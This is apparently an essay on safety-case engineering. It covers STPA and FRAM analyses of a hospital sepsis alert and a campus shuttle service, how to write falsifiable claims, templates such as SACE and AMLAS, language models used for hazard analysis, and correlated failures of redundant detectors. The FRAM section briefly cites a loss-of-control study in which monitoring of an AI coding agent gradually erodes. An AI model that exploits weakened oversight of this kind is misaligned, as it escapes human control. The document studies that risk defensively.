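A complete entry has five parts: the controller, the type of unsafe action, the action itself, the context, and the hazard. The context is essential because not calling the doctor is safe for most patients. The number of entries grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a small system with 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

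Loss scenarios are the fourth step. A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action comes about, or how a safe one fails to have its effect. For a patient with sepsis who goes untreated after an alert, the explanations might include these:

- The nurse sees the alert but has learned to expect a false alarm.
- The nurse checks the record, but the latest temperature in it is six hours old.
- The nurse calls, but the doctor is in a room with no phone signal.
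- The doctor orders antibiotics, but the ward has run out of them.

An analyst who looked only for bad decisions could easily miss the third and fourth scenarios, because everyone in them decided correctly. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios, similar to the fixed format for unsafe control actions. He wants it to help beginners who get stuck at this step and to let reviewers look for gaps.

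### From too many alerts to a missed patient

The first of those scenarios uses invented numbers. A real hospital would take its numbers from its own alert log and patient records.

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through the wards in a month and 20 of them develop sepsis. The specification requires an alert whenever a patient's estimated risk is above 5%. The model flags 160 patients, of whom 16 have sepsis, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases that it flags, is 80%. Only one alert in ten is for a patient with sepsis, but that is consistent with the specification, which requires an alert for a patient with a 6% risk even though such a patient usually won't have sepsis.

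In the first month, nurses examine every flagged patient, which takes nearly 27 hours at ten minutes each. Ten of the 16 patients with sepsis already look ill, so the nurses would have called a doctor without the alert. The other six look well, so only they benefit from the alert.

After a few months of mostly false alarms, the nurses start to glance at flagged patients from the doorway and examine only the ones who look ill. This frees hours for patients who need them, so it isn't simply carelessness. But the patients they no longer examine include the six for whom the alert was useful. One of the six, a man, looks comfortable when his alert appears at 2 a.m., and the nurse dismisses it. By 6 a.m. his blood pressure has collapsed. The doctor comes at once and orders antibiotics, four hours later than she could have.

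The alert now fails for 10 of the 20 patients with sepsis, because the model misses four and nurses dismiss the alerts for another six. This failure rate is 50%, compared with 24% in the fault tree. The committee's monthly report still shows a sensitivity of 80%, because the model has not changed.

Written out as a path, the scenario has six steps.

| Step | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
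| Most alerts concern patients without sepsis | Compare the alert log with confirmed diagnoses |
| Nurses come to expect false alarms | Ask them what share of alerts they think are true |
| They stop examining flagged patients who look well | Compare the times of alerts and examinations |
| Nobody finds out which dismissed patients had sepsis | Look for any report that links dismissals to later diagnoses |
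| A patient with sepsis who looks well gets no call | Review dismissed alerts for patients later diagnosed |
| Antibiotics come too late | Measure the time from alert to first dose |

Tracing the path also helps engineers choose a control. An engineer who saw only the missed patient might try to make the model more sensitive, which would usually produce more alerts and might make the problem worse. Suppose the committee instead raises the threshold so that the model flags only 60 patients. Twelve of them have sepsis, and four of those 12 look well. Sensitivity falls to 60%, but if the nurses examine all 60 patients, the alerts help four patients, up from none. The hospital would have to measure whether nurses keep examining flagged patients when one alert in five is true.

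Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, found a similar path in a much less dangerous system, an app that recommends hiking trails. They had added a dashboard with automatic alerts so that staff could monitor the app. When they applied the third and fourth steps of STPA to their own design, they judged it naive because nothing ensured that an operator would check the dashboard regularly or keep checking it after too many notifications. The analyst should repeat the steps on each proposed control, as with the guide words.

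### When ordinary variation adds up

Some harm occurs without any single unsafe action, when small, normal variations in linked tasks happen to combine. Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is for these cases. According to Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, an analyst using STPA starts by looking for control actions that could be unsafe, while an analyst using FRAM starts by asking whether normal variation could cause harm even if every control works as designed.

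FRAM describes each task, or function, by up to six aspects. This is how they might look for a nurse assessing a sepsis alert.

| Aspect | Meaning | In the nurse's task |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the task | An alert on the screen |
| Output | What the task produces | A call to the doctor or a dismissal |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | A nurse is free |
| Resource | What it uses up | Ten minutes of the nurse's time |
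| Control | What guides it | The ward's sepsis procedure |
| Time | When it must happen | Within an hour of the alert |

The analyst then links the functions wherever the output of one is an aspect of another, and considers what happens if several are performed at the slow or careless end of their normal range at the same time.

Suppose the hospital allows nurses an hour to enter a patient's temperature and heart rate in the record. They usually do so at scattered times, but on a busy evening they all catch up just before the shift changes. The model receives everything at once and sends six alerts within a minute. Only one nurse is free, so the last patient waits 50 minutes before anyone looks at him. By then his measurements are almost two hours old, even though nobody has broken a rule. On a quiet evening the same six alerts would have been spread out, and no patient would have waited.

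One pattern Carlucci and colleagues describe is drift, in which several safeguards weaken together because they are under the same pressure. Their case was an AI coding agent inside a software company, where staff might remove monitoring rules that had never caught anything and grant more exceptions over time. In the hospital, a shortage of nurses could weaken three safeguards that are separate on paper, by delaying data entry, shortening assessments and leaving less time to review dismissed alerts.

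FRAM suits the sepsis alert better once a ward has used the alert for a while. The method models how people actually work, so analysts need to observe them. The written procedure would not show that nurses enter data in a rush before seven. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents and acknowledge that they modelled the work as people imagine it. They did not confirm that any of their patterns occurs in practice. STPA can start earlier, from a sketch of the design, and it identifies a specific action that someone can forbid or guard against. Carlucci and colleagues suggest using STPA first, although they ran the two in parallel.

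FRAM also needs some care with learned components, because it normally assumes that technology varies little. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop that assumption for their coding agent, and anyone analysing a sepsis model that performs differently on different wards would have to do the same.

The results of both methods depend heavily on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect different people to draw different control structures from the same sources and to find different hazards. This is a reason to have a second group independently trace the most serious causes in a safety case, and to investigate any path that only one group found.

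### Does STPA find more than the older methods?

Leveson writes in the *Handbook* that in all the comparisons with older methods, STPA found every scenario they did and many more, at much lower cost. However, she invented STPA and gives no figures there.

EPRI, whose members are power companies, made the most detailed comparison. Its engineers tried six methods on digital control systems in nuclear plants and presented the results at the 2013 meeting. One trial used a real incident involving an emergency system that injects coolant into a reactor. The system's turbine had started to turn, but a limit switch, which detects the position of a part, was late in sending the signal that enabled the controls. The turbine tripped (shut itself down), although Bruce Geddes of the EPRI team stressed that nothing had failed.

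In a trial that the slides for *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* call a blind study, Thomas applied STPA using only the conceptual design. He found that late feedback could lead to one of the unsafe control actions he had identified, and he listed the limit switch as a possible cause of late feedback. According to Geddes, the engineers told Thomas to stop there because he had found the cause. The plant had found it only after the incident and had solved the problem by bypassing the switch.

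This is encouraging, but it is one incident, and the analyst was an expert who had helped to develop the method. The engineers listening to him knew the answer. In real use nobody would have told him to stop, so he would have had to decide which items on his list deserved attention. A fairer test would also count the items that led nowhere.

The older methods did better on EPRI's other incident. A plant needed four pumps to supply enough cooling water for its condenser at full power. A fault tree showed that losing just two communication modules could stop too many pumps, despite the system's redundancy. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) then showed that both modules could fail together if the board connecting them failed. This had happened at the plant when technicians replacing one faulty module dropped a screw, which shorted the board and disabled the other module. Engineers with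 about 30 years of experience had left that failure out of their FMEA.

However, this trial was not blind either. Geddes said the team tried HAZOP to see whether it would find the event the plant had reported. They also needed a trained facilitator from Rolls-Royce, who took them through the method at least twice.

Two members of the NRC committee doubted that STPA was new. John Stetkar called it "nothing more than a truth table", because a person still has to judge whether each combination of conditions is hazardous. He said that with billions of combinations, that person would lose interest by number 38. He also pointed out that designers of diesel generators had dealt with this kind of control problem 50 years earlier. Dennis Bley observed that STPA's four ways an action can be unsafe were similar to HAZOP's guide words.

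Thomas replied that the table was only half of the method and that analysts could usually shrink it. The turbine table shrank to about seven rows. He also mentioned a Brazilian nuclear engineer who had worked through 200 rows in two days and considered this little work compared with an FMEA of several thousand pages. I think Stetkar is right that people still have to make the judgements, but that is a weak objection to a method meant to direct their judgement to the right places. His point about experience is more serious, because it suggests that someone who knew diesel generators could have found the problem without STPA.

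EPRI's team recommended using STPA with other methods. Dave Blanchard told the committee that probably no single method could be both complete and reasonably quick, and he proposed using a fault tree to find the dangerous behaviours and STPA to find out how the digital system could produce them. The NRC's summary of a later EPRI presentation repeats that no one method was sufficient. Bley advised that one closely integrated team should do the whole analysis, since specialists working separately would miss how the pieces fit together.

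Google piloted STPA on the reliability of its own services. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a 2021 account of the pilot, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They identified defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This was little effort for that result. But Google was judging its own pilot after the incidents had happened, and no second team analyzed the same services with a fault tree or an FMEA.

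In a separate document, the NRC concludes that STPA can be more effective than FMEA and fault trees for hazards with systemic causes, and cites research by people who did not develop STPA. That seems reasonable. The EPRI and Google results support using STPA for paths to harm in which no part fails, but they are too few and too informal to show how many such paths it misses. A better trial would present several incidents to teams that knew none of them, and give each team one method and the same amount of time.

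### Help from language models

Writing 320 loss scenarios by hand is slow, so several groups have tried using large language models. Hong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify hazards for their trail app. The model produced 1,159 hazards from 145 losses in a few minutes, for less than two dollars. With a person supervising, they merged these into 50, including some they would not have thought of, such as the app recommending trails in dangerous conditions.

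Raeisdanaei and colleagues measured quality more directly. They gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system and lists of losses and hazards, and had it write 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators who knew STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios both correct and useful. By the paper's account, earlier results were worse, with one study finding fewer than half of the outputs correct, another finding about half correct, and a third describing the results as unreliable without human intervention.

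The 98% for scenarios is less impressive than it looks, because the list of hazards included some from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. One was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which has nothing to do with aircraft brakes. The annotators still marked all 22 as correct and useful. Another scenario was the structural failure of a wing, a component failure that any FMEA would include. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend the 22 on the grounds that a scenario need not involve a particular control action, but an engineer working on brakes would have little use for them. The researchers also warn that their handbook example may have been in the model's training data.

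Even a perfect score would not show that the model had found every way the system could cause harm, because the annotators saw only the scenarios it wrote. They could measure how many of those were good but not how many good ones it had left out. Suppose the sepsis alert could harm a patient in 60 ways. A model that listed 49 of them would score the same as one that described a single way in 49 different wordings, and both could omit the case of the patient missed at 2 a.m.

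GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably write better scenarios, but it would still need a different kind of test. Testers could collect unpublished incidents, give the model only the design documents from before each incident, and count how many of the real causes it listed. Until somebody has done this for a similar system, the hospital can reasonably use a language model to suggest scenarios, but not as evidence that its list is complete. The hospital should also ask the night nurses which alerts they ignore.

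## Write the claims and place them in the argument

An analysis of the shuttle service might identify forty paths from cause to harm. A tired author could cover them all with the single claim "Emergent behaviour has been considered." The claim is probably true, because people met to discuss the subject, but it would still be true if six stopped shuttles were blocking a fire engine.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) specifies that a claim is about a property of a particular object. The tired author's sentence has the wrong object because it describes the analysts' work instead of the shuttles. Gleirscher and Carlan (2017) observed that safety arguments also tend to stay too abstract in other ways. Authors offer a large package of documents as a single piece of evidence, squeeze complicated reasoning into one step, and state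 assumptions that nobody can trace.

### The parts of a usable claim

A better claim would be "when a fire alarm stops all six shuttles, two remote operators clear the fire lane within four minutes," because anyone can check it with a stopwatch. The full entry in the safety case has seven parts.

| Part | In the fire-alarm claim |
|---|---|
| Cause | A fire alarm sends people onto the loop and stops several shuttles at once |
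| Path | The shuttles stand in the fire lane, so the fire engine cannot reach the building |
| Control | Two remote operators drive the shuttles out of the lane |
| Conditions and scale | At most six shuttles, two operators on duty, a working mobile network, and marshals who keep people out of the lane |
| Limit | The lane is clear four minutes after the alarm |
| Owner | The campus transport manager |
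| What would prove it false | A drill or a real alarm after which a shuttle is still in the lane at four minutes |

The limit is based on the fire engine's travel time from the station to the campus, which is at least four minutes. If the author had copied the limit from the shuttles' test results, it would only describe what the shuttles already do. At one minute per shuttle, two operators need three minutes to move six shuttles. The hospital started with one operator, who would need six minutes, so the claim would be false with that staffing.

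The scale matters as much as the limit, because with eight shuttles the two operators would use up all four minutes. Some delays grow much faster than the fleet does. Burton and colleagues list tipping points among the features of complex systems, and the queue for a single operator has one. If calls for help arrive every 90 seconds and each takes a minute, no queue forms, but if they arrive every 50 seconds, the queue grows by one shuttle every five minutes for as long as calls continue at that rate. A test at the slower rate would not reveal this growth.

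If the control depends on a learned component, the conditions should include that component's version. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications rely on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice.

The owner has to be someone who can change the control. A transport manager who cannot hire a second operator cannot stop the claim from becoming false. The observation that would disprove the claim should also be one that somebody will make in good time. The hospital could hold a fire drill every three months instead of waiting for a real fire to test the claim.

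### Two more weak claims

The safety case for the sepsis alert might contain the claim "nurses receive training in how to respond to alerts." This is easy to prove and has little to do with the patient missed at 2 a.m. The nurse who dismissed his alert knew how to respond, but had learned that most alerts were false. A stronger version would be:

> False alarms do not delay antibiotics by leading nurses to skip flagged patients who look well. The alert committee sets the threshold so that at least one alert in five is true. On the adult wards, with at most 60 alerts a month, nurses examine within 30 minutes at least 95% of flagged patients who look well. The chief nurse owns the claim. The claim is false if the rate falls below 95% in any month.

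The words "who look well" matter because the alert is most useful for these patients. Suppose 20 of the 60 flagged patients look ill and 40 look well. If nurses examine all 20 who look ill but only 28 of the others, they have examined 80% of the flagged patients but skipped 30% of those who look well. The author should measure the limit only on the people the path runs through. The hospital also needs a rule for who "looks well", such as normal temperature, pulse and blood pressure when the alert appeared.

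The third weak claim concerns the motorway car: "the car complies with the regulations for lane-keeping systems." In 2021 a car could comply with them and still drive past a red X into a closed lane. Suppose a driver who is reading needs 15 seconds to take over and change lanes. At 60 mph the car covers about 400 metres in that time. The claim might become:

> When a red X closes the lane ahead, the car asks the driver to take over at least 400 metres before the closed stretch, at speeds up to 60 mph, by day and night and in heavy rain. The manufacturer's head of safety owns the claim. If the car asks later than this on even one recorded approach, the claim is false.

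The manufacturer cannot meet this claim's condition alone, because the road authority has to display the sign early enough for the car to see it. Somebody at the road authority should agree to that condition in writing. Otherwise the gap between the two sets of rules remains, and the manufacturer's safety case depends on a condition that the road authority has not agreed to meet.

People can also satisfy a claim in a way that makes the system useless. The alert committee could keep one alert in five true by raising the threshold until the model flagged hardly anyone. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in SimLingo, a driving system that takes instructions in ordinary language. One pattern in its safety case supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as an order to reverse when someone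 is behind it. A car that refused every instruction would meet that claim. The other pattern supports the claim that the car accepts adequate instructions. The sepsis claim also needs a second claim alongside it, perhaps "the model flags at least 60% of patients with sepsis."

Another claim in the SimLingo case is that the system can "process information properly based from the camera". Nobody could prove this false without deciding what "properly" means. A vague claim is fine near the top of an argument if the claims below it define the vague word, but it is a bad place for an argument to end.

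### Absent, bounded, detected, or survivable

Lee and colleagues divide claims about AI systems into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based claims, and expect real claims to overlap. For a systemic cause, I find it more useful to divide claims by what happens to the cause.

| Kind of claim | For the blocked fire lane | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| The cause is absent | No shuttle route uses the fire lane | Anyone can check it on a map, and it holds however the shuttles behave |
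| The effect is bounded | A stopped shuttle always leaves four metres of the lane clear | It holds for one shuttle or six, whatever stopped them |
| Staff detect it in time | The control room sees within ten seconds that several shuttles have stopped, and clears the lane within four minutes | It allows for a cause that nobody can remove |
| The service stays safe without knowing the cause | Ground staff can push any stopped shuttle aside within a minute | It covers causes that nobody has thought of |

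Burton and colleagues describe controls that suppress the causes of complexity and controls that make complexity less likely to lead to a failure. The first two rows roughly follow that distinction. The best claim, when it can be made, is that the cause is absent. For example, if the route is moved away from the fire lane, there is no need to count operators, test the phone network or train marshals. But moving the route may be expensive, and it is much easier to show that a road is absent than that a behaviour is. A claim that visitors never step in front of shuttles on purpose could not realistically be supported.

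Bounding the effect suits causes that will certainly occur. However, a bound often depends on an assumption about size, for example that a fire engine fits through a four-metre gap. A new, wider engine could make the claim false even if the shuttles haven't changed.

For a claim about detection to hold, the time to notice the problem plus the time to respond must be less than the time until harm. In the control room, noticing takes ten seconds and responding takes three minutes, which together are less than the four minutes until harm. On the wards, detection can come too late. With the higher threshold, the alert helps about four patients a month who would otherwise look too well to worry about. If nurses stopped examining such patients on the first of the month, all four would have missed their examination by the time a monthly report arrived. A weekly report would still be too late for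 one of them, on average, so detection should back up the threshold and not replace it.

Claims that the service stays safe even when nobody knows the cause of a failure are the only ones that help with an unforeseen failure. They are also the easiest to overstate, because an author can write "whatever stopped it" without having tested much. For example, if ground staff can't push a shuttle whose brakes have locked on, the claim should exclude locked brakes, and the safety case needs another measure for them, such as a tow vehicle.

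A catastrophic cause needs more than one kind of claim, but two claims give little extra protection if the same event defeats both. Operators in the control room learn about stopped shuttles over the mobile network and move them over the same network. If a fire brings the network down, they can't detect stopped shuttles or move them, so both claims fail. A claim that shuttles can be pushed by hand adds more protection than a claim about a second remote-control system, because pushing a shuttle doesn't require the network.

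### Weave the claims in, or give them a branch

Burton and colleagues expect thinking about complexity to help most when people write the safety case, because it leaves fewer gaps in the argument. They do not say whether an author should address complexity within the existing claims or write separate claims about systemic causes.

In the single-operator example, an author who weaves complexity through the case would mention in the claims about braking, remote control, the phone network and evacuation that several shuttles may stop together. Every engineer would then see the problem in the part of the case they already read. But when the hospital buys two more shuttles, somebody has to find and correct all four mentions, and will probably miss one. It is also unclear who is responsible for the problem, since the braking team can assume that the network team is dealing with it.

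With a separate branch, the author writes the claim once, under one owner, where a reviewer can find it. The reviewer can also easily notice if the branch is empty or thin, whereas they would have to read all of a woven case to discover that systemic causes were missing. But engineers may treat a separate branch as someone else's responsibility. Suppose the braking team makes the shuttles stop for pedestrians who are further away. This strengthens the team's own claim, but the shuttles also stop more often outside the emergency entrance, and the team has no reason to open the branch where that matters.

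The two routes work better together. The claims about systemic failure and their evidence go in a separate branch, and the component claims include short references to that branch.

```
TOP  The shuttle service is acceptably safe on the campus loop in daylight
 |
 +-- A   Each shuttle controls the hazards it can cause alone
 |    +-- A1  A shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian  [affects B1, B2]
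 |    +-- A2  A shuttle moves off only when its doors are shut
 |
 +-- B   The service controls each systemic cause on the list
 |    +-- B1  After a fire alarm, the fire lane is clear in four minutes
 |    +-- B2  No shuttle blocks the emergency entrance for over 20 seconds
 |
 +-- C   The service stays safe when nobody knows what went wrong
      +-- C1  Ground staff can push a stopped shuttle aside in a minute
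```

The note beside A1 is the woven part. Anyone who changes how the shuttle brakes for pedestrians has to check B1 and B2 before finishing the change. The note contains no facts about operators or fire engines, so it does not go out of date when the fleet grows.

I would put a cause in branch B if controlling it takes more than one team, and leave it in branch A if one team can control it alone. Some causes will be hard to place, but that matters less than giving each one a single place in the argument and a single owner.

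### Turn an STPA analysis into claims

The results of STPA form a chain from losses to scenarios, so an author can turn them into claims by denying each one. *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, by Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, shows how to do this for the computer that controls a train's doors. One hazard is that the door closes on a person in the doorway, and the corresponding claim is that the design mitigates it. Below that claim are claims about unsafe control actions, such as failing to order the door to open when someone is in the way, and below those are claims about the causes of those actions, such as an unreliable sensor.

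*A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering* (Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak, 2024) uses a similar pattern with six levels. One branch of the sepsis case would look like this, with each claim depending on the one below it.

```
LOSS            No patient dies because treatment for sepsis came late
   |
HAZARD          Patients with sepsis get treatment within the time limit
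   |
CONTROL ACTION  Nurses use the call to the doctor safely
   |
UNSAFE ACTION   Nurses do not fail to call about a flagged sepsis patient
   |
SCENARIO        False alarms do not lead nurses to skip patients who look well
   |
CONTROL         The threshold keeps at least one alert in five true
```

The full tree is much wider, because every hazard has several unsafe actions, each with several scenarios. Ahlbrecht and colleagues use a program to generate the tree from the STPA results. When one control addresses several scenarios, the program links to the existing claim instead of copying it, which avoids the duplication found in a woven case.

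The demonstration of the method uses a system that warns pilots about other aircraft. In one scenario, the warning comes too late because the designers assumed that pilots react faster than they do. The pattern leads from that assumption up to the loss of an aircraft, so a reviewer can see why an easily overlooked number in the software matters.

Some claims can come from analyses other than STPA. Gleirscher and Carlan propose a pattern that also draws on fault trees, failure-mode tables, and the resulting requirements and design changes. This pattern would suit the shuttle because its door sensor can simply break.

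Splitting an argument by hazard can hide conflicts between hazards. In the train example, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani list two more hazards: the door opens when the train is moving or not in a station, and passengers cannot get out in an emergency. If a fire breaks out while the train is standing in a tunnel, preventing one hazard conflicts with preventing the other. One team could prove that the doors never open between stations, and another could prove that passengers can leave quickly at a platform. Each branch would look sound on its own, so somebody has to read across the branches and write a claim about the train in the tunnel.

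### Why complete links do not mean a complete analysis

Traceability means that a reader can follow each claim to the analysis it came from and to the evidence that supports it. Ahlbrecht and colleagues use software to check for this. It flags unjustified assumptions, undeveloped claims, and unsafe actions with no scenarios. In their demonstration, it raised an error because nobody had yet done a planned peer review. These checks are useful in a safety case with hundreds of claims, where people lose track of them.

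But suppose the hospital's analysts had never thought of the nurse who expects a false alarm. The tree would still contain scenarios about the old temperature reading, the doctor without a phone signal and the ward without antibiotics. Each would have a control supported by evidence, and the software would find nothing wrong, because it can check the links between the scenarios people wrote down but can't detect a missing one. The case would even look slightly better, because it would have fewer unfinished claims.

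Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani say that analysts commonly miss scenarios and causes at this step. Yet their diagram includes an assumption that verifying the requirements for each scenario "addresses all causal factors". By definition, an assumption in Goal Structuring Notation has no support beneath it, so nobody has to prove one of the strongest claims in the argument. Ahlbrecht and colleagues improve on this by attaching a justification to every assumption, such as a review of the list of unsafe actions. They also acknowledge that a systematic analysis does not guarantee full coverage.

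A review can show that several people looked at the list and found nothing to add, which is a weaker claim than "the analysts identified all scenarios". I think the author should claim only what the review can support, such as "A second team, working from the same design and without seeing our list, found no further path to a late treatment." That claim can turn out to be false, and the hospital learns something useful if it does.

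### Join the branch to the published templates

An author can usually start from a template. The University of York has published two that many safety cases for automated systems could use, and *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they fit together. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system, and AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a learned component inside it. Both divide the work into phases, and each phase produces documents that fill in a ready-made piece of argument.

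SACE has eight phases, and the systemic branch connects to all of them.

| SACE phase | What belongs there from the systemic branch |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The system boundary and the assumptions about what lies outside it |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The ranked list of candidate causes |
| 3. Safe operating concept | What the service should do, such as give way to an ambulance |
| 4. Safety requirements | The limits, such as a clear fire lane in four minutes |
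| 5. Design | The controls, with learned components passing to AMLAS |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Broken parts that contribute to a systemic failure |
| 7. Operation outside the intended context | Claims that the service stays safe whatever went wrong |
| 8. Verification | The evidence for each claim |

The author has to define the system in phase 1 as the whole shuttle service, because someone could complete all eight phases for a single shuttle and never come across the queue for the operator.

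Two smaller analyses connect SACE to AMLAS. One looks for errors in the system's picture of its surroundings, and the other looks for decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect. These faults roughly match model mismatch and decision mismatch, and the blocked ambulance could involve either. They need different claims, since training the shuttle's software to recognise ambulances would not stop it from waiting for pedestrians while an ambulance is behind it.

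AMLAS has six phases: scoping the component's role, setting its requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. The systemic branch matters most when the team sets the requirements. A data scientist given only the requirement "flag at least 80% of patients with sepsis" could deliver the original alert, with nine false alarms for every true one. The branch adds a second requirement, that at least one alert in five must be true. The hospital's model cannot meet both, because it flagged 80% of cases at the old threshold and only 60% at the new one. It is better to discover this while setting requirements than on the ward. The hospital can then look for a better model, accept the lower figure, or give nurses more time.

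The York paper states that its approach does not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs. It also reports wider experience with AMLAS than with SACE. People have used AMLAS for a satellite system that detects wildfires and for decision support in health care, and a team that included none of AMLAS's developers used it for a car's emergency braking. An author who follows SACE therefore has fewer examples to draw on and will have to justify more choices without precedent.

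*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a more recent proposal from York, takes a whole-system approach to the safety of AI systems. BIG stands for Balanced, Integrated and Grounded. In an argument of this kind, the systemic branch should sit beside, rather than under, the claims about learned components. The shortage of operators is not a property of any model, so an author who files it under the pedestrian detector will assign it to someone who can do nothing about it.

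### Can a claim address something unpredictable?

The strict definition of emergence raises an objection to writing these claims. If nobody can predict an emergent behaviour from the parts and their interactions, then any behaviour an author can name in a claim was not emergent. Branch B would then contain only the easy cases, and readers may take its length as evidence that the safety case also covers the hard ones.

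One reply is that the claims concern causes and controls, so the author doesn't need to predict the behaviour. This works very well for some claims. If no shuttle route uses the fire lane, the shuttles cannot block it by stopping there, however strangely they behave, and the author doesn't need to know how a crowd and six shuttles would interact. The author doesn't need to know this to claim that people can push a shuttle aside by hand, either.

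It works less well for numerical claims. The four-minute limit depends on a forecast that at most six shuttles will stop and that an operator can move one in a minute, even with alarms ringing and people on the road. If the crowd behaves unexpectedly, the forecast may be wrong. The author also still has to think of the cause before naming it.

Another reply is that people call many things unpredictable when they have only looked at the parts one at a time, and that simulating the whole system can reveal them. Suppose shuttles run five minutes apart, two passengers a minute arrive at each stop, and each passenger takes six seconds to board. Normally ten people are waiting and boarding takes a minute. If one shuttle falls a minute behind, twelve people are waiting at its next stop, so it loses another 12 seconds. Only eight are waiting for the shuttle behind it, which gains 12 seconds. The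 gap between them shrinks from four minutes to three minutes 36 seconds, and the effect grows at every stop.

| Stops after the delay | Gap between the two shuttles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 min 0 s |
| 1 | 3 min 36 s |
| 2 | 3 min 5 s |
| 3 | 2 min 24 s |
| 4 | 1 min 33 s |
| 5 | 0 min 26 s |

By the sixth stop the shuttles are together. If that stop is the emergency entrance, two shuttles now stand where the designers allowed room for one. Neither shuttle's software describes travelling in pairs, and a test of a single shuttle would never show the bunching, but the author can find it in a few minutes with a spreadsheet. The author can then write an ordinary claim, such as "the control room holds back any shuttle that is less than two minutes behind the one in front."

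A strict reader could answer that this was never emergent, because the calculation used only the parts and their interactions. I think that is correct, and it helps the case for specific claims. Under the strict definition, traffic jams would not be emergent either, since simple computer models of cars following one another produce them. If the definition excludes everything a simulation can find, it excludes a large share of the systemic failures that engineers worry about, and the objection does not apply to those failures.

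Burton and colleagues say that simulation allows more targeted testing of rare and critical situations, but needs a further argument that it is accurate and that its results carry over to the real world. The spreadsheet above, for example, assumes that passengers board at a steady rate and that nobody walks to a quieter stop. The SimLingo safety case makes a more serious assumption. It relies on a driving simulator and states, as part of its context, that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Pedestrians who behave randomly don't learn, so such a simulation will never include visitors who discover that a shuttle always stops for them and start to step out on purpose, no matter how long it runs.

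So a claim that rests on a simulation needs a supporting claim that the simulation includes the interaction in question. For the visitors, supporting that claim might mean watching real people on the loop in the first and tenth weeks and checking whether the simulated visitors change in the same way.

The objection does hold for causes that nobody has imagined and no simulation contains. An author should not write "the service has no other emergent behaviour", since no observation could support it. These causes belong in Branch C. There the author can claim that ground staff can push a stopped shuttle aside within a minute, and test the claim by asking two of them to try it with a full shuttle on the steepest part of the loop.

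## Write claims about learned components that fail together

The blocked fire lane and the bunched shuttles would cause trouble even if programmers had written all the shuttle's software by hand. Learned components add other systemic causes of failure. Two detectors can miss the same pedestrian, and small errors can build up as one component passes its results to the next. A model can distort the data that engineers use to retrain it, and an update can put the same weakness into every vehicle overnight. An AMLAS argument covers a single learned component, so claims about these causes belong in the systemic branch of the safety case.

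### Two detectors that miss the same pedestrian

Suppose the manufacturer gives the shuttle a second pedestrian detector. The first uses a camera and the second uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The shuttle brakes if either detects somebody. In tests, each misses one pedestrian in 1,000, so the author multiplies the two rates and claims that both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million.

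The multiplication is correct only if the detectors fail independently, meaning that a miss by the camera doesn't make a miss by the lidar more likely. Suppose instead that all the misses occur in 1% of situations, such as heavy rain at dusk, and that each detector misses one pedestrian in ten there. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall. But if their misses are independent within those situations, they both miss one pedestrian in 100 there and one in 10,000 overall, which is 100 times as often as the claim stated.

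Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general rule for programs that different people write to the same specification:

> Chance that both fail = (mean chance of failure)² + variance

The variance measures how much the chance of failure differs between situations. In the example, the mean is 0.001, so its square is 0.000001. Adding the variance of 0.000099 gives 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

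Although the programmers in this model do not copy from one another, their programs fail together because some inputs are hard for everybody. The failures would be independent only if every input were equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Adding more programs therefore helps less than it would if the programs failed independently. In one example, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and the system takes a majority vote. If failures were independent, five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under the model it takes 17. On an input that most programmers get wrong, extra programs make a wrong majority more likely. These examples use invented failure patterns, since nobody had measured how difficulty varies between inputs. The rule also gives an average over many possible pairs of programs, and a particular pair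 could fail on entirely different inputs.

Engineers can try to obtain such a pair by deliberately making the two channels different. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. They found that this diversity makes simultaneous failure less likely, and that in theory the pair can fail together less often than independent channels would. Suppose the camera misses people only in low sun and the lidar only in thick fog. If the two conditions never occur together, the detectors never miss the same person. In the formula, the product of the two channels' means replaces the squared mean, and their covariance replaces the variance. The covariance is negative here because situations that are hard for one channel are easy for the other.

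### How often learned components share their errors

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or simple pictures. They measured the correlation between the networks' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. The correlation was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for pictures, and giving the two networks different designs barely changed it. Training them on separate data lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65, but also made them less accurate.

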